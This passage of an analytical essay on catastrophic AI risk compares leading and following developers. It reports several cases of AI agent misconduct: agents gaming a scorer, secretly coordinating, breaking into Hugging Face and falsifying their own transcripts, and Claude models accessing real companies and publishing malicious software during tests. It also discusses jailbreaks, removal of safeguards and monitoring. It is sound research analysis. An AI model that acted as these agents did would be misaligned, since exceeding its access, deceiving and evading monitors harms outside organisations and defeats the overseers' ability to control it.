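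Results from Concordia AI, which runs a platform in China for monitoring catastrophic AI risks, seem to contradict this. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers and found that open-weight and proprietary models were generally similar in capability and safety. Open-weight models scored notably lower only in biology.

But Concordia AI's safety scores describe how models respond with their safeguards in place, and a determined attacker can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model. The scores are better evidence of how much developers differ in the effort they put into safeguards, whether or not they publish their models' weights. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. On a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak, 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100, and only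 the Claude and GPT families did so consistently.

Law-abiding people already switch to models that refuse less, as the theory predicts. Timm and colleagues used open-weight models to rate their harmful test questions because closed models often refused. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face did the same when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, because Claude's safeguards misclassified its defensive work as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter in July arguing that defenders need open models for this reason.

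Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. If an open-weight model can do a harmful task, an attacker needs a few hours' work and the hardware to use it for that task, whatever the closed developers do. The leaders' safeguards can still protect against harmful tasks that only their models can do. This protection is valuable because it covers the newest and most dangerous capabilities, but it lasts only until an open-weight model catches up.

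### How much does the help matter?

All of this holds only if a compliant model would make an attack much more likely to succeed. The best experiment so far found no such effect. In a February 2026 study for the non-profit Active Site, Hong and colleagues gave laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus to 153 people with minimal experience of biology. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

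Every model of that generation may have fallen short of the formula's t for a novice who wanted to make a virus. If so, it hardly mattered whose safeguards were weakest. The result is a reason not to rely only on written tests, where models do far better. On one set of virology problems, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%.

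The trial is limited evidence, though. Nine completions are too few to rule out that AI halved the success rate or roughly doubled it. The trial included no trained biologists, who might get more from the same answers. The models are also more than a year old, and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 did help non-experts in Anthropic's own test.

Specialists disagree about how much the need for laboratory skill protects against biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments which rely on this barrier create a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The biosecurity professionals Olvera interviewed for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* were less worried. They said that biological weapons are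 rare partly because nobody can aim or time them, and that AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier. But the inability to aim may not deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

A biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and a way to release the agent, and RAND counts getting information from a model as one small step. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders whichever model the customer used, so the weakest model doesn't set the risk alone. Hacking has fewer such obstacles. Working code from a model can be most of the attack, and a target with unpatched software may have little protection beyond the model's safeguards. The weakest-link argument is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, at least until models become much better at helping people in the laboratory.

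## For loss of control, does the danger appear first at the leaders?

Attackers pick the model with the weakest safeguards, but an AI system can escape control wherever it is running. The case for worrying most about the leading developers rests on three claims. A system must be very capable to escape with catastrophic results. Systems that capable exist first inside the leading companies, often before release. And the first such loss of control may be permanent, leaving people unable to correct the mistake.

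Even if all three claims are true, going first doesn't automatically make the leader's risk matter more. In the survival formula, a leader with a 5% risk and a follower with a 20% risk leave a 76% chance of avoiding catastrophe, whichever goes first. The order matters only if it changes those risks. The leader's risk may be higher because nobody has handled such a system before, and the follower's may be lower because it can learn from what happened to the leader.

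### How capable is capable enough?

To cause a loss of control, a system must act against its developer's intentions and be able to get away with it. Fairly weak models already do things people wouldn't approve of. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models in 11 situations where they could misbehave, for instance by hiding a message that recommended shutting the AI down. The researchers varied 12 features of these situations and used more than 600,000 responses to estimate how much each feature multiplied the odds of misbehaviour. Six features, such as a threat to replace the model, were strategic, meaning they affected what the model stood to gain. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

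Strategic and non-strategic features explained the misbehaviour about equally well, and the balance didn't shift as models became more capable. More capable models did tend to react more strongly when their goals conflicted with people's, though individual models varied a lot. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence about trends, and misbehaviour was so rare at first that they had to redesign their tests to see any. But they found no sign that calculated disobedience suddenly begins at the frontier.

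The ability to do serious damage, by contrast, probably does appear first at the leaders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they used several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found one another pooled their discoveries and computing power. A follower with the same model but a tenth of the chips would have had far fewer agents. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, so the leaders' head start is probably temporary.

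A catastrophe may not require a very capable system. An OpenAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, guesses that if AI turns out very badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of harms with no single event to blame. In that case, the followers' less capable systems would contribute from the start, and the argument for watching the leaders would be much weaker.

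### What happened inside the leading companies

OpenAI's agents had begun communicating without permission in May, while the company was training research models that it didn't intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed messages and forbidden internet access late that month. The people who handled a related breakdown in early July didn't understand how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to wipe the agents' message board, and they let the hacking tests resume. By 8 July the agents had built a new board, and on 11 July they began their attack on Hugging Face.

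Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone.

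Most of the agents had already found their answers by cheating, but they wrongly expected an automatic scorer to reject those answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many joined even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Others refused, and OpenAI found a few that tried to stop private data from leaving.

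OpenAI already had precautions that might have prevented this, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It ran the agents without the instructions and filters that restrain its public models. Its automatic monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it was using in August, after the attack, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also estimates that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT.

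Companies switch safeguards off during tests to find out what a model can do, so the newest and least understood models may run with less protection than the ones the public uses. That is a problem for Carlsmith's hope that early failures will happen under the closest watch. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to keep them contained.

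Willison (2026) recounts that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that Anthropic blamed misconfigured environments run by a third party. The models' instructions had described a simulation with no internet access.

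The three models behaved differently once they were outside. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that reached 15 real systems within an hour. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring it uses for public models, but all three still had their safety training.

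Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Leading companies run tests by the hundred thousand, so even a rate that low can produce several such runs.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also misbehaved when a government tester ran them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, with seven models. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into public software and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

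Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions, as did one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts an earlier one left behind, so these counts may overstate the difference between models.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The barrier around its internal systems held, and its general security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, three days after it began. Staff stopped the tests within an hour. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the exercise itself, and it admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to complete within the permitted limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where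 they had everything they needed.

More cases may well turn up. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another in August, which its testing partner Irregular had found.

This evidence supports the claim that dangerous systems appear first at the leaders, and often before release, since an unreleased model drove the worst attack. It doesn't show that leaders are unusually bad at controlling their systems. A careless follower with the same model might have had more trouble, and the precautions that failed were fairly ordinary. They required someone to check a configuration, switch on an existing monitor or pass on a warning.

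### Would the first failure be the last?

The failures of 2026 left time to respond. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and both companies paused some of their work afterwards. If a catastrophe comes only after several such warnings, going first is less dangerous, and followers can read the leader's reports before they face the same problem.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up* gives a reason to expect warnings. Its author thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures are related to the task they were given. A model may cheat or break rules to finish, but it doesn't pretend to work while secretly pursuing its own goal. People can then use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because a monitor with its own instructions has no reason to cover for the model it watches. The author accepts that real scheming could emerge in more capable models,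 but expects developers to see signs of it if they monitor throughout training.

The attack on Hugging Face mostly fits this description. The agents were trying to pass a test, and when OpenAI ran its monitors afterwards, they were good at recognising the misbehaviour. But agents with different tasks also helped one another, sometimes risking their own success to gather information for the group. The argument for AI monitors depends on systems with different instructions not helping one another. These agents, though, all stood to gain from fooling the same scorer, and a monitor wouldn't.

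The agents also worked on ways to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined were false in places, always on a small scale. Collman, Rogero and Brewer had warned in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the research institute MIRI, that people may have only a narrow window, or none at all, to detect a dangerous capability before the model learns to hide it. If they are right, the absence of alarming test results will be weaker evidence of safety as models improve.

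A warning is also useless if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several that OpenAI missed or didn't follow up. The first sign its staff noticed came about six weeks before the attack. The evidence so far is against the idea that the first failure of any kind must be fatal. It is much less reassuring about a failure by a system that could prevent people from correcting it, since no such system has existed. The argument from the frontier has to rely on reasoning about future systems for that case, and the leader's record with milder warnings isn't encouraging.

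### What silence from other developers is worth

Every case so far involves a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Other developers may have had incidents too, because an incident becomes public only if somebody notices it, traces it to a model and reports it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers each have a 50% chance of having had an incident like Anthropic's. The open developer would find and publish an incident 80% of the time, and the secretive one only 10% of the time. If neither publishes anything, the chance that it had an incident falls to 17% for the open developer but only to 47% for the secretive one, so the secretive developer's silence is almost no evidence that it had no incident.

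Its chance of discovery could easily be that low. Anthropic, which has a reputation for care, didn't notice its April incident until late July, and began to look only after a rival's embarrassment. PBS reports that two of the three victims hadn't noticed either. A large attack is harder to overlook. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, but it didn't know whose agent had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If OpenAI had stayed quiet, people might have known about the attack but been unable to attribute it to any developer.

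Leaders also have more incidents to report because they test more. The known cases happened during hacking tests with some safeguards off, so a developer that never runs such tests avoids this kind of incident without its models being any safer. It may discover the same behaviour later, when customers are using its models. But testing also adds some risk, since Anthropic's tests of its models led to break-ins at three organisations.

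Some evidence suggests that the underlying behaviour is widespread. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) summarises an AISI study in which all five frontier models tried to cheat on hacking tests, with 475 runs per model. Cheating on a test is much milder than breaking into a company, but an attempt to cheat led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. Followers that train agents in similar ways should expect similar behaviour once their models are capable enough.

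They might not notice, however. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and "gaping holes" in the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. The institute urges DeepSeek to publish a full safety framework and governance structure. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey.

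Disclosure can also have consequences that discourage it. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might deter other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls about their text, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, but the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. If every developer had to provide this information after a serious incident, comparisons of their records would be much more meaningful.

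### Can a reckless company also be a competent one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, also think a sloppy company could build very dangerous AI, which some people doubt. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they write that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Their examples are Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose management downplayed a flaw in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Both firms were giants of their industries and still are. For AI, they cite a July 2025 headline about xAI winning a US defence contract while its chatbot Grok was calling itself Adolf Hitler.

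Two famous examples show that a company can be both reckless and competent, but not that the two usually go together, since firms that cut corners and went bankrupt are less memorable. Carelessness about loss of control may also hurt the product in a way that Volkswagen's cheating didn't, because customers want agents that follow instructions. OpenAI's agents used an enormous amount of computing power on their attack without improving their scores, and a company that wants useful agents has a commercial reason to fix this. It has less reason to fix faults that seldom appear in ordinary use, and these could include the ones that matter most for a catastrophe.

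Carlsmith's observation that responsible developers tend to have more money and talent suggests the opposite, and the institute's ratings give it some support. Seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The overall score is on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
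| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The three companies at the top of the ratings are also among the leaders in capability, while DeepSeek and Mistral are followers. The main exception is xAI, which has had the money to stay close to the frontier but still gets a failing rating. It dropped from fourth place to seventh in half a year. Because the institute mostly chose companies with highly capable models, the ratings can't show how careful smaller developers are.

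Secrecy may account for part of the gap. The experts relied mainly on public information, and the Future of Life Institute admits it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Leaving out the grades for sharing information doesn't change the top four, but a company that publishes little will also do badly in most other areas. The grades for current harms depend more on outside tests of the models, and there Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud come close to OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

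The institute also finished collecting evidence before the summer's incidents came to light, and high marks for good procedures don't guarantee that a company follows them everywhere. The experts rated OpenAI best at assessing risks, partly for the breadth of its tests, but in July its agents escaped from one of those tests. The same edition recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using models internally before it uses them widely.

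Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the experts are comparing one reckless company with another. They think Anthropic gets credit for caution only because observers are "grading on a curve". Anthropic's head puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and they point out that no normal industry would praise a company for taking such a chance with everyone's lives. They also complain that Anthropic changes its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it can't meet them.

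Collman and colleagues examined five companies' safety policies, mostly from early 2025, and found that none provided for estimating the total probability of a catastrophe, as mature industries such as nuclear power and spaceflight would. They thought Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies were stronger than the others but still full of dangerous gaps. Anthropic had standards for releasing models and protecting them from theft, but none for training them, although training can be dangerous too. A year later, OpenAI's agents first exchanged messages during training. Some of the policies have since improved, and Google DeepMind's now covers misaligned models and internal use.

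The ratings partly support these critics. No company scored above D+ in existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of very powerful systems. The gap between the best and worst companies is also smaller there than in any other area, though an F doesn't show how far below the standard a company is.

A small gap in care between the leader and a follower would favour the frontier-first view, because the follower would then pose the greater risk only if it were very likely to become able to cause a catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 make it harder to believe that the risk is very low at a company that tests a new model with its monitors off, but they don't show how much worse a less careful company would have done with the same model.

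## Can a careful leader protect everyone from careless followers?

A leader that keeps its own systems under control might use them to stop a follower's failure from becoming a catastrophe, in which case followers' recklessness would matter much less. Without such a defence, every additional follower adds risk, so much of the dispute between the two views depends on how well the defence would work.

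Let g be the chance that the leader's defences stop a catastrophe that a follower would otherwise cause. If nothing else reduces the follower's risk, q in the survival formula is 1 − g. With the same invented risks as before, 5% for the leader and 20% for each follower, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is as follows.

| g | One follower | Ten followers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.33 |
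| 75% | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The leader's own risk is the larger of the two once g exceeds 75% with one follower, or about 97% with ten. The last column assumes that the defence succeeds or fails separately against each follower. If it instead works against either all of them or none, the chance at g = 90% is 0.87 rather than 0.78.

### One bad apple or one good one

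Both positions appear in the online debate over Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the West's AGI work. One side holds that "one bad apple spoils the bunch". On this view, each additional project adds another chance of building a misaligned AGI, and an aligned one wouldn't cancel out the danger because attack is easier than defence. People die easily and give in to threats, so a rogue system might gain control by extorting only a few. Building an aligned system three months before somebody else builds a misaligned one therefore wouldn't help much.

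The other side replies that one responsible developer could protect everyone. It could share a working alignment method, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that seeks power. It could also show that safe development is profitable, which would leave its rivals without an excuse for neglecting safety. And a misaligned system is less frightening when it is surrounded by powerful aligned ones than when it has no equals.

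Suppose five projects each have an independent 40% chance of building an aligned system. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, which is the relevant figure if one aligned system is enough to protect everyone. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, all five projects must succeed, and the chance of that is 1%.

The sceptics doubt that a company would give its competitors such valuable research. They also think that evidence of danger would help mainly by persuading governments to step in, which would amount to central control anyway. But the two sides' views are closer than their slogans. The main defender of the idea that a careful leader can protect everyone thinks this is easy now and will be for the next few years, and accepts that the balance could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

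### Must the first developer stop all the others?

In *AGI Ruin*, an essay from June 2022, Yudkowsky argues that the danger from careless developers requires the leader to do more than hold back. Because suitable chips are widely available and algorithms keep improving, he expects five other actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, followed by weaker and weaker ones. If the big developers all held back, they would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

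Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a leader achieves little by building a system that is safe because it is weak. A sponge is also safe, but building one doesn't stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. In his view, while few developers have AGI, one of them must use it for a *pivotal act*, a step large enough to prevent everyone else from building a misaligned one. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He thinks no weak system could carry out a pivotal act, so the leader has to align a system that is already capable of killing everyone.

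If he is right, the recklessness of followers is a reason to develop the best possible alignment methods for the leader. A method that is easy for followers to adopt would only delay the danger, because sooner or later some actor wouldn't use it.

Yudkowsky's forecast about the spread of capabilities looks reasonable so far. Followers have matched leaders' hacking abilities within months, though nobody has yet built the kind of system he means. It is less clear that protection has to come from one decisive act, since people protect themselves against disease and crime with many partial measures, none of which would be enough alone. Yudkowsky would answer that partial measures fail against something much smarter than people, and that the first such failure is final. That could be true of superhuman AI, but it is a poor basis for judging how well society can defend itself against a terrorist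 using a chatbot.

### Adaptation time

Partial measures take time to build, and the capability lag provides some of that time. *Adaptation time* is the period in which society can prepare for a capability before it becomes common. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why leaders can expect such a period. It writes a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is spending on training compute. As chips and algorithms improve, f changes so that the same spending yields higher performance.

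More efficient AI development helps followers catch up, but the biggest spenders also get more for their money, so they keep discovering new capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to build defences against weaker ones. The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling, as happened long ago with reading handwritten digits.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, distinguish between controlling a capability and adapting to it, which means reducing the harm it does once people have it. They describe three kinds of adaptation. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less worthwhile, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Against cyberattacks on power or water supplies, these could mean international agreements on justice, AI-assisted security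 and plans for rapid repair. The leader's AI can help with some of this, but governments and other companies would have to do most of it.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". Society can lengthen it by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting the capability earlier. If defences take A months to build, the forecast comes W months before a leader has the capability, and followers lag by L months, the defences are ready in time if

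A ≤ W + L.

If followers trail the leader by four to seven months, work on a defence that takes a year must begin at least five months before the leader reaches the dangerous capability. Toner accepts that this buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation more dangerous.

If society adapts successfully, a careless follower becomes less dangerous even if its behaviour doesn't change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes this in its definition of risk, so a model that is too dangerous to release in an unprepared society can be acceptable in a prepared one. Few societies look well prepared. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested.

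### What early access for defenders achieved in 2026

The best test of this idea so far is in cyber security, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find and repair flaws first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. GLM-5.3, which matched it on one test of developing cyber attacks, came out in August, so the defenders had a head start of about four months.

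By May, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. By the end of July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

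Repairs were much slower. By May, the volunteers and others who maintain open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had also asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) puts the total in October at over 9,300 patches for more than 135,000 flaws. If each patch repaired one flaw, about 7% of the flaws had been repaired.

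The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. AISI's tests do show that Mythos Preview was unusually good at carrying out complete attacks, which is a different skill from finding flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes after seven months. That count seems to cover open-source software and not the partners' own code, which would explain why it is so much lower than 9,300.

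Most of the larger figures come from Anthropic or from 33 organisations that reported their results to it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) instead uses public records of software flaws to compare large American technology firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian firms that didn't. The American firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

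Attackers exploited the same number of flaws within a month of disclosure as before, but the share they exploited fell by about two thirds because firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody had attacked. This is good evidence that announcing thousands of flaws didn't help attackers much, and weaker evidence that early access prevented attacks. The main benefit may come later, if the easiest flaws are gone by the time attackers have better models.

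The protection was also uneven. Mosk warns that restricted access creates a gap in security between countries. Independent researchers who sell their findings narrowed that gap a little by reporting about half as many flaws in the protected firms' code and more in other firms' code. But an attacker who can't break into a large technology company can still try a hospital that hasn't installed its updates.

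Limits on access can also shut out defenders, as when Claude's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack. In October, Anthropic began offering vetted security teams three levels of access with fewer restrictions, and the first level covers investigations like that one.

### Why biology is harder to defend

Gleave thinks safeguards can slow the misuse of AI for hacking only a little, so defenders have to work faster. He wants them to fix flaws, rewrite old code in languages that prevent common memory errors, and use AI to make it easier to prove that important components are correct. For biological weapons he would rely more on safeguards, because people's vulnerabilities to disease are much harder to fix than flaws in software.

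A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day. If an AI system designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to everyone at risk. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that defenders can't make up for it even with a superior model.

But many biological defences don't depend on having the best AI. Toner, who says she isn't an expert in the field, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Governments can start on these before any model is dangerous, so a leader may help most by warning them early.

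Toner believed this warning had already come for models that help novices make known pathogens. The Active Site trial found no such benefit from models released in mid-2025, so she may have been too early. That is no reason to delay the defences, because some could take years. Until they exist, g is probably low for biological attacks, and a follower's weak safeguards remain dangerous even if the leader has a much better model.

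Toner doesn't extend her argument to loss of control. People have often adapted to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. A leader's aligned systems might be able to detect and contain a follower's rogue system, particularly if the leader's systems were more capable and had more computing power. Nobody has tested this defense against a system that could cause a catastrophe.

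### What it costs to rely on the leader

A leader strong enough to stop every dangerous follower could also abuse that power. Forethought worries that a single Western project would leave fewer independent experts able to expose wrongdoing, and would have less reason to share its best systems. A small group could use those systems to seize power, perhaps after secretly training them to be loyal to it. Laws could limit the project, but it might ignore them once it was powerful enough. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging Western projects into one would do more harm than good. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI progress then accelerated enough.

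Several leaders could share the work of defence, which would avoid some of this. But Glasswing already gives Anthropic, a private company, considerable power over whose software gets the best protection, and Anthropic works with the US government to vet the members of its least restricted tier.

Stopping followers permanently would require even more power. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. The equivalent bottleneck for AI keeps weakening as training gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone who owns a large enough plot of land.

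Relying on a careful leader also encourages racing, because any developer that believes it is the most careful can use the strategy to justify hurrying. Forethought notes that a larger American lead could leave more time to pause later, but that China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan.

The defence also depends on whether the leader's own models are aligned. Mythos 5, a later model in the family that Glasswing's partners use, published malicious software during one of Anthropic's tests. A system that protects power grids and banks can do more damage if it fails, so using it more widely may raise the leader's risk. In the example with one follower, increasing g from 50% to 90% is worthwhile only if the leader's risk stays below about 13%. With ten followers, the same increase would be worthwhile even if the leader's risk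 rose to 58%.

People who are most afraid of followers may therefore accept enormous risks from the leader. Yudkowsky writes that he would take a system that could perform a pivotal act if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A decision like that depends on an estimate of g. The leader would probably make that estimate itself, even though it would gain the most power if others believed that only its systems could protect them.

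## What would an alignment method for the least careful developer look like?

If the leaders' defences can't stop every dangerous follower, much depends on how followers treat their own models. A research team might therefore design an alignment method for the developer that takes the fewest precautions. Researchers usually show that a method works by carefully applying it themselves to a model they know well. A careless developer may never hear of the method, decide against it or apply it incorrectly, and the developer's customers may undo it.

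### From a published method to a safer model

A published method makes a model safer in use only if the developer hears of the method, chooses it, carries it out correctly and keeps it when a deadline approaches. The people who later use or modify the model also have to leave the method in place.

Careless developers can fail at every step of using an alignment method. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so it is unclear whether anyone there would read a paper on alignment. A company that does hear of a problem may not plan to fix it. One developer told Adam Gleave that a fix wasn't on its roadmap. Correct execution is hard even for companies with safety staff. OpenAI left its monitors off during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A developer facing a deadline may drop a method that delays a release by a week. If the developer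 publishes the model's weights, a user can, within hours, remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Suppose a method removes a fraction e of a developer's risk if all five steps succeed, and does nothing otherwise. If aₖ is the chance that step k succeeds once the earlier steps have, the expected reduction in risk is

e × a₁ × a₂ × a₃ × a₄ × a₅.

In a hypothetical comparison, an elaborate method removes 90% of the risk and a crude one removes 30%, but each has five steps and removes nothing if any step goes wrong. A careful developer gets each step right 95% of the time with either method, so the elaborate method removes 70% of the risk on average and the crude one 23%. A careless developer gets each step right 50% of the time with the elaborate method and 90% of the time with the crude one, so the elaborate method removes only 3% of the risk on average and the crude one 18%.

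The formula also shows where more research would help. Even if the elaborate method worked perfectly in the laboratory, it would remove only 3% of the careless developer's risk. Making one of the five steps certain would double the method's effect.

### A company with ten worried employees

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes four situations an AI developer might be in. The most cautious developer wants a solid argument that its systems are safe. It aims for a less than 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if the AI tries hard to get around the precautions. A reasonable developer in a rush wants to be careful but has too little time. An unreasonable developer in a rush is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. The last developer is fighting a war for survival and considers losing control to an AI no worse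 than losing to its enemy.

Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, doubts that competition will let other developers be as careful as the most cautious one. He worries that too many safety plans assume a responsible developer with a large lead. A rushed, unreasonable company could be the clear leader or one of several companies with similar models.

His example is a company that talks about the risks of AI without taking them seriously, but employs ten people who do take misalignment seriously. Managers let the ten do what they like as long as that is easier than firing them. Their methods have to use few resources, and he sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. The methods also must not disrupt colleagues' work, because the company will drop anything that makes a colleague's job harder. Any method that affects colleagues' work has to be very simple, but the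 ten can use complicated methods within their own team.

Readers of Shlegeris's post thought even this was optimistic. One pointed out that ten people are 1% of a thousand-person company, and that a team the company doesn't value would get less than 1% of the computing power, perhaps 0.3%. The same reader argued that a safety team can do almost nothing useful without affecting colleagues' work, because it has to bother people just to find out what they are doing. Another suggested safety measures that also improve the product, which the company would want anyway.

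A company with ten worried employees isn't the worst case, since the least careful developer may have nobody who would even look for a method. To be useful to such a developer, a method would need most of the following properties:

- It costs very little or makes the model more useful, so the developer has a selfish reason to choose it and keep it.
- It works by default, for instance because it is built into the training software or into a model that the developer starts from.
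- It loses its effect gradually when somebody uses it badly.
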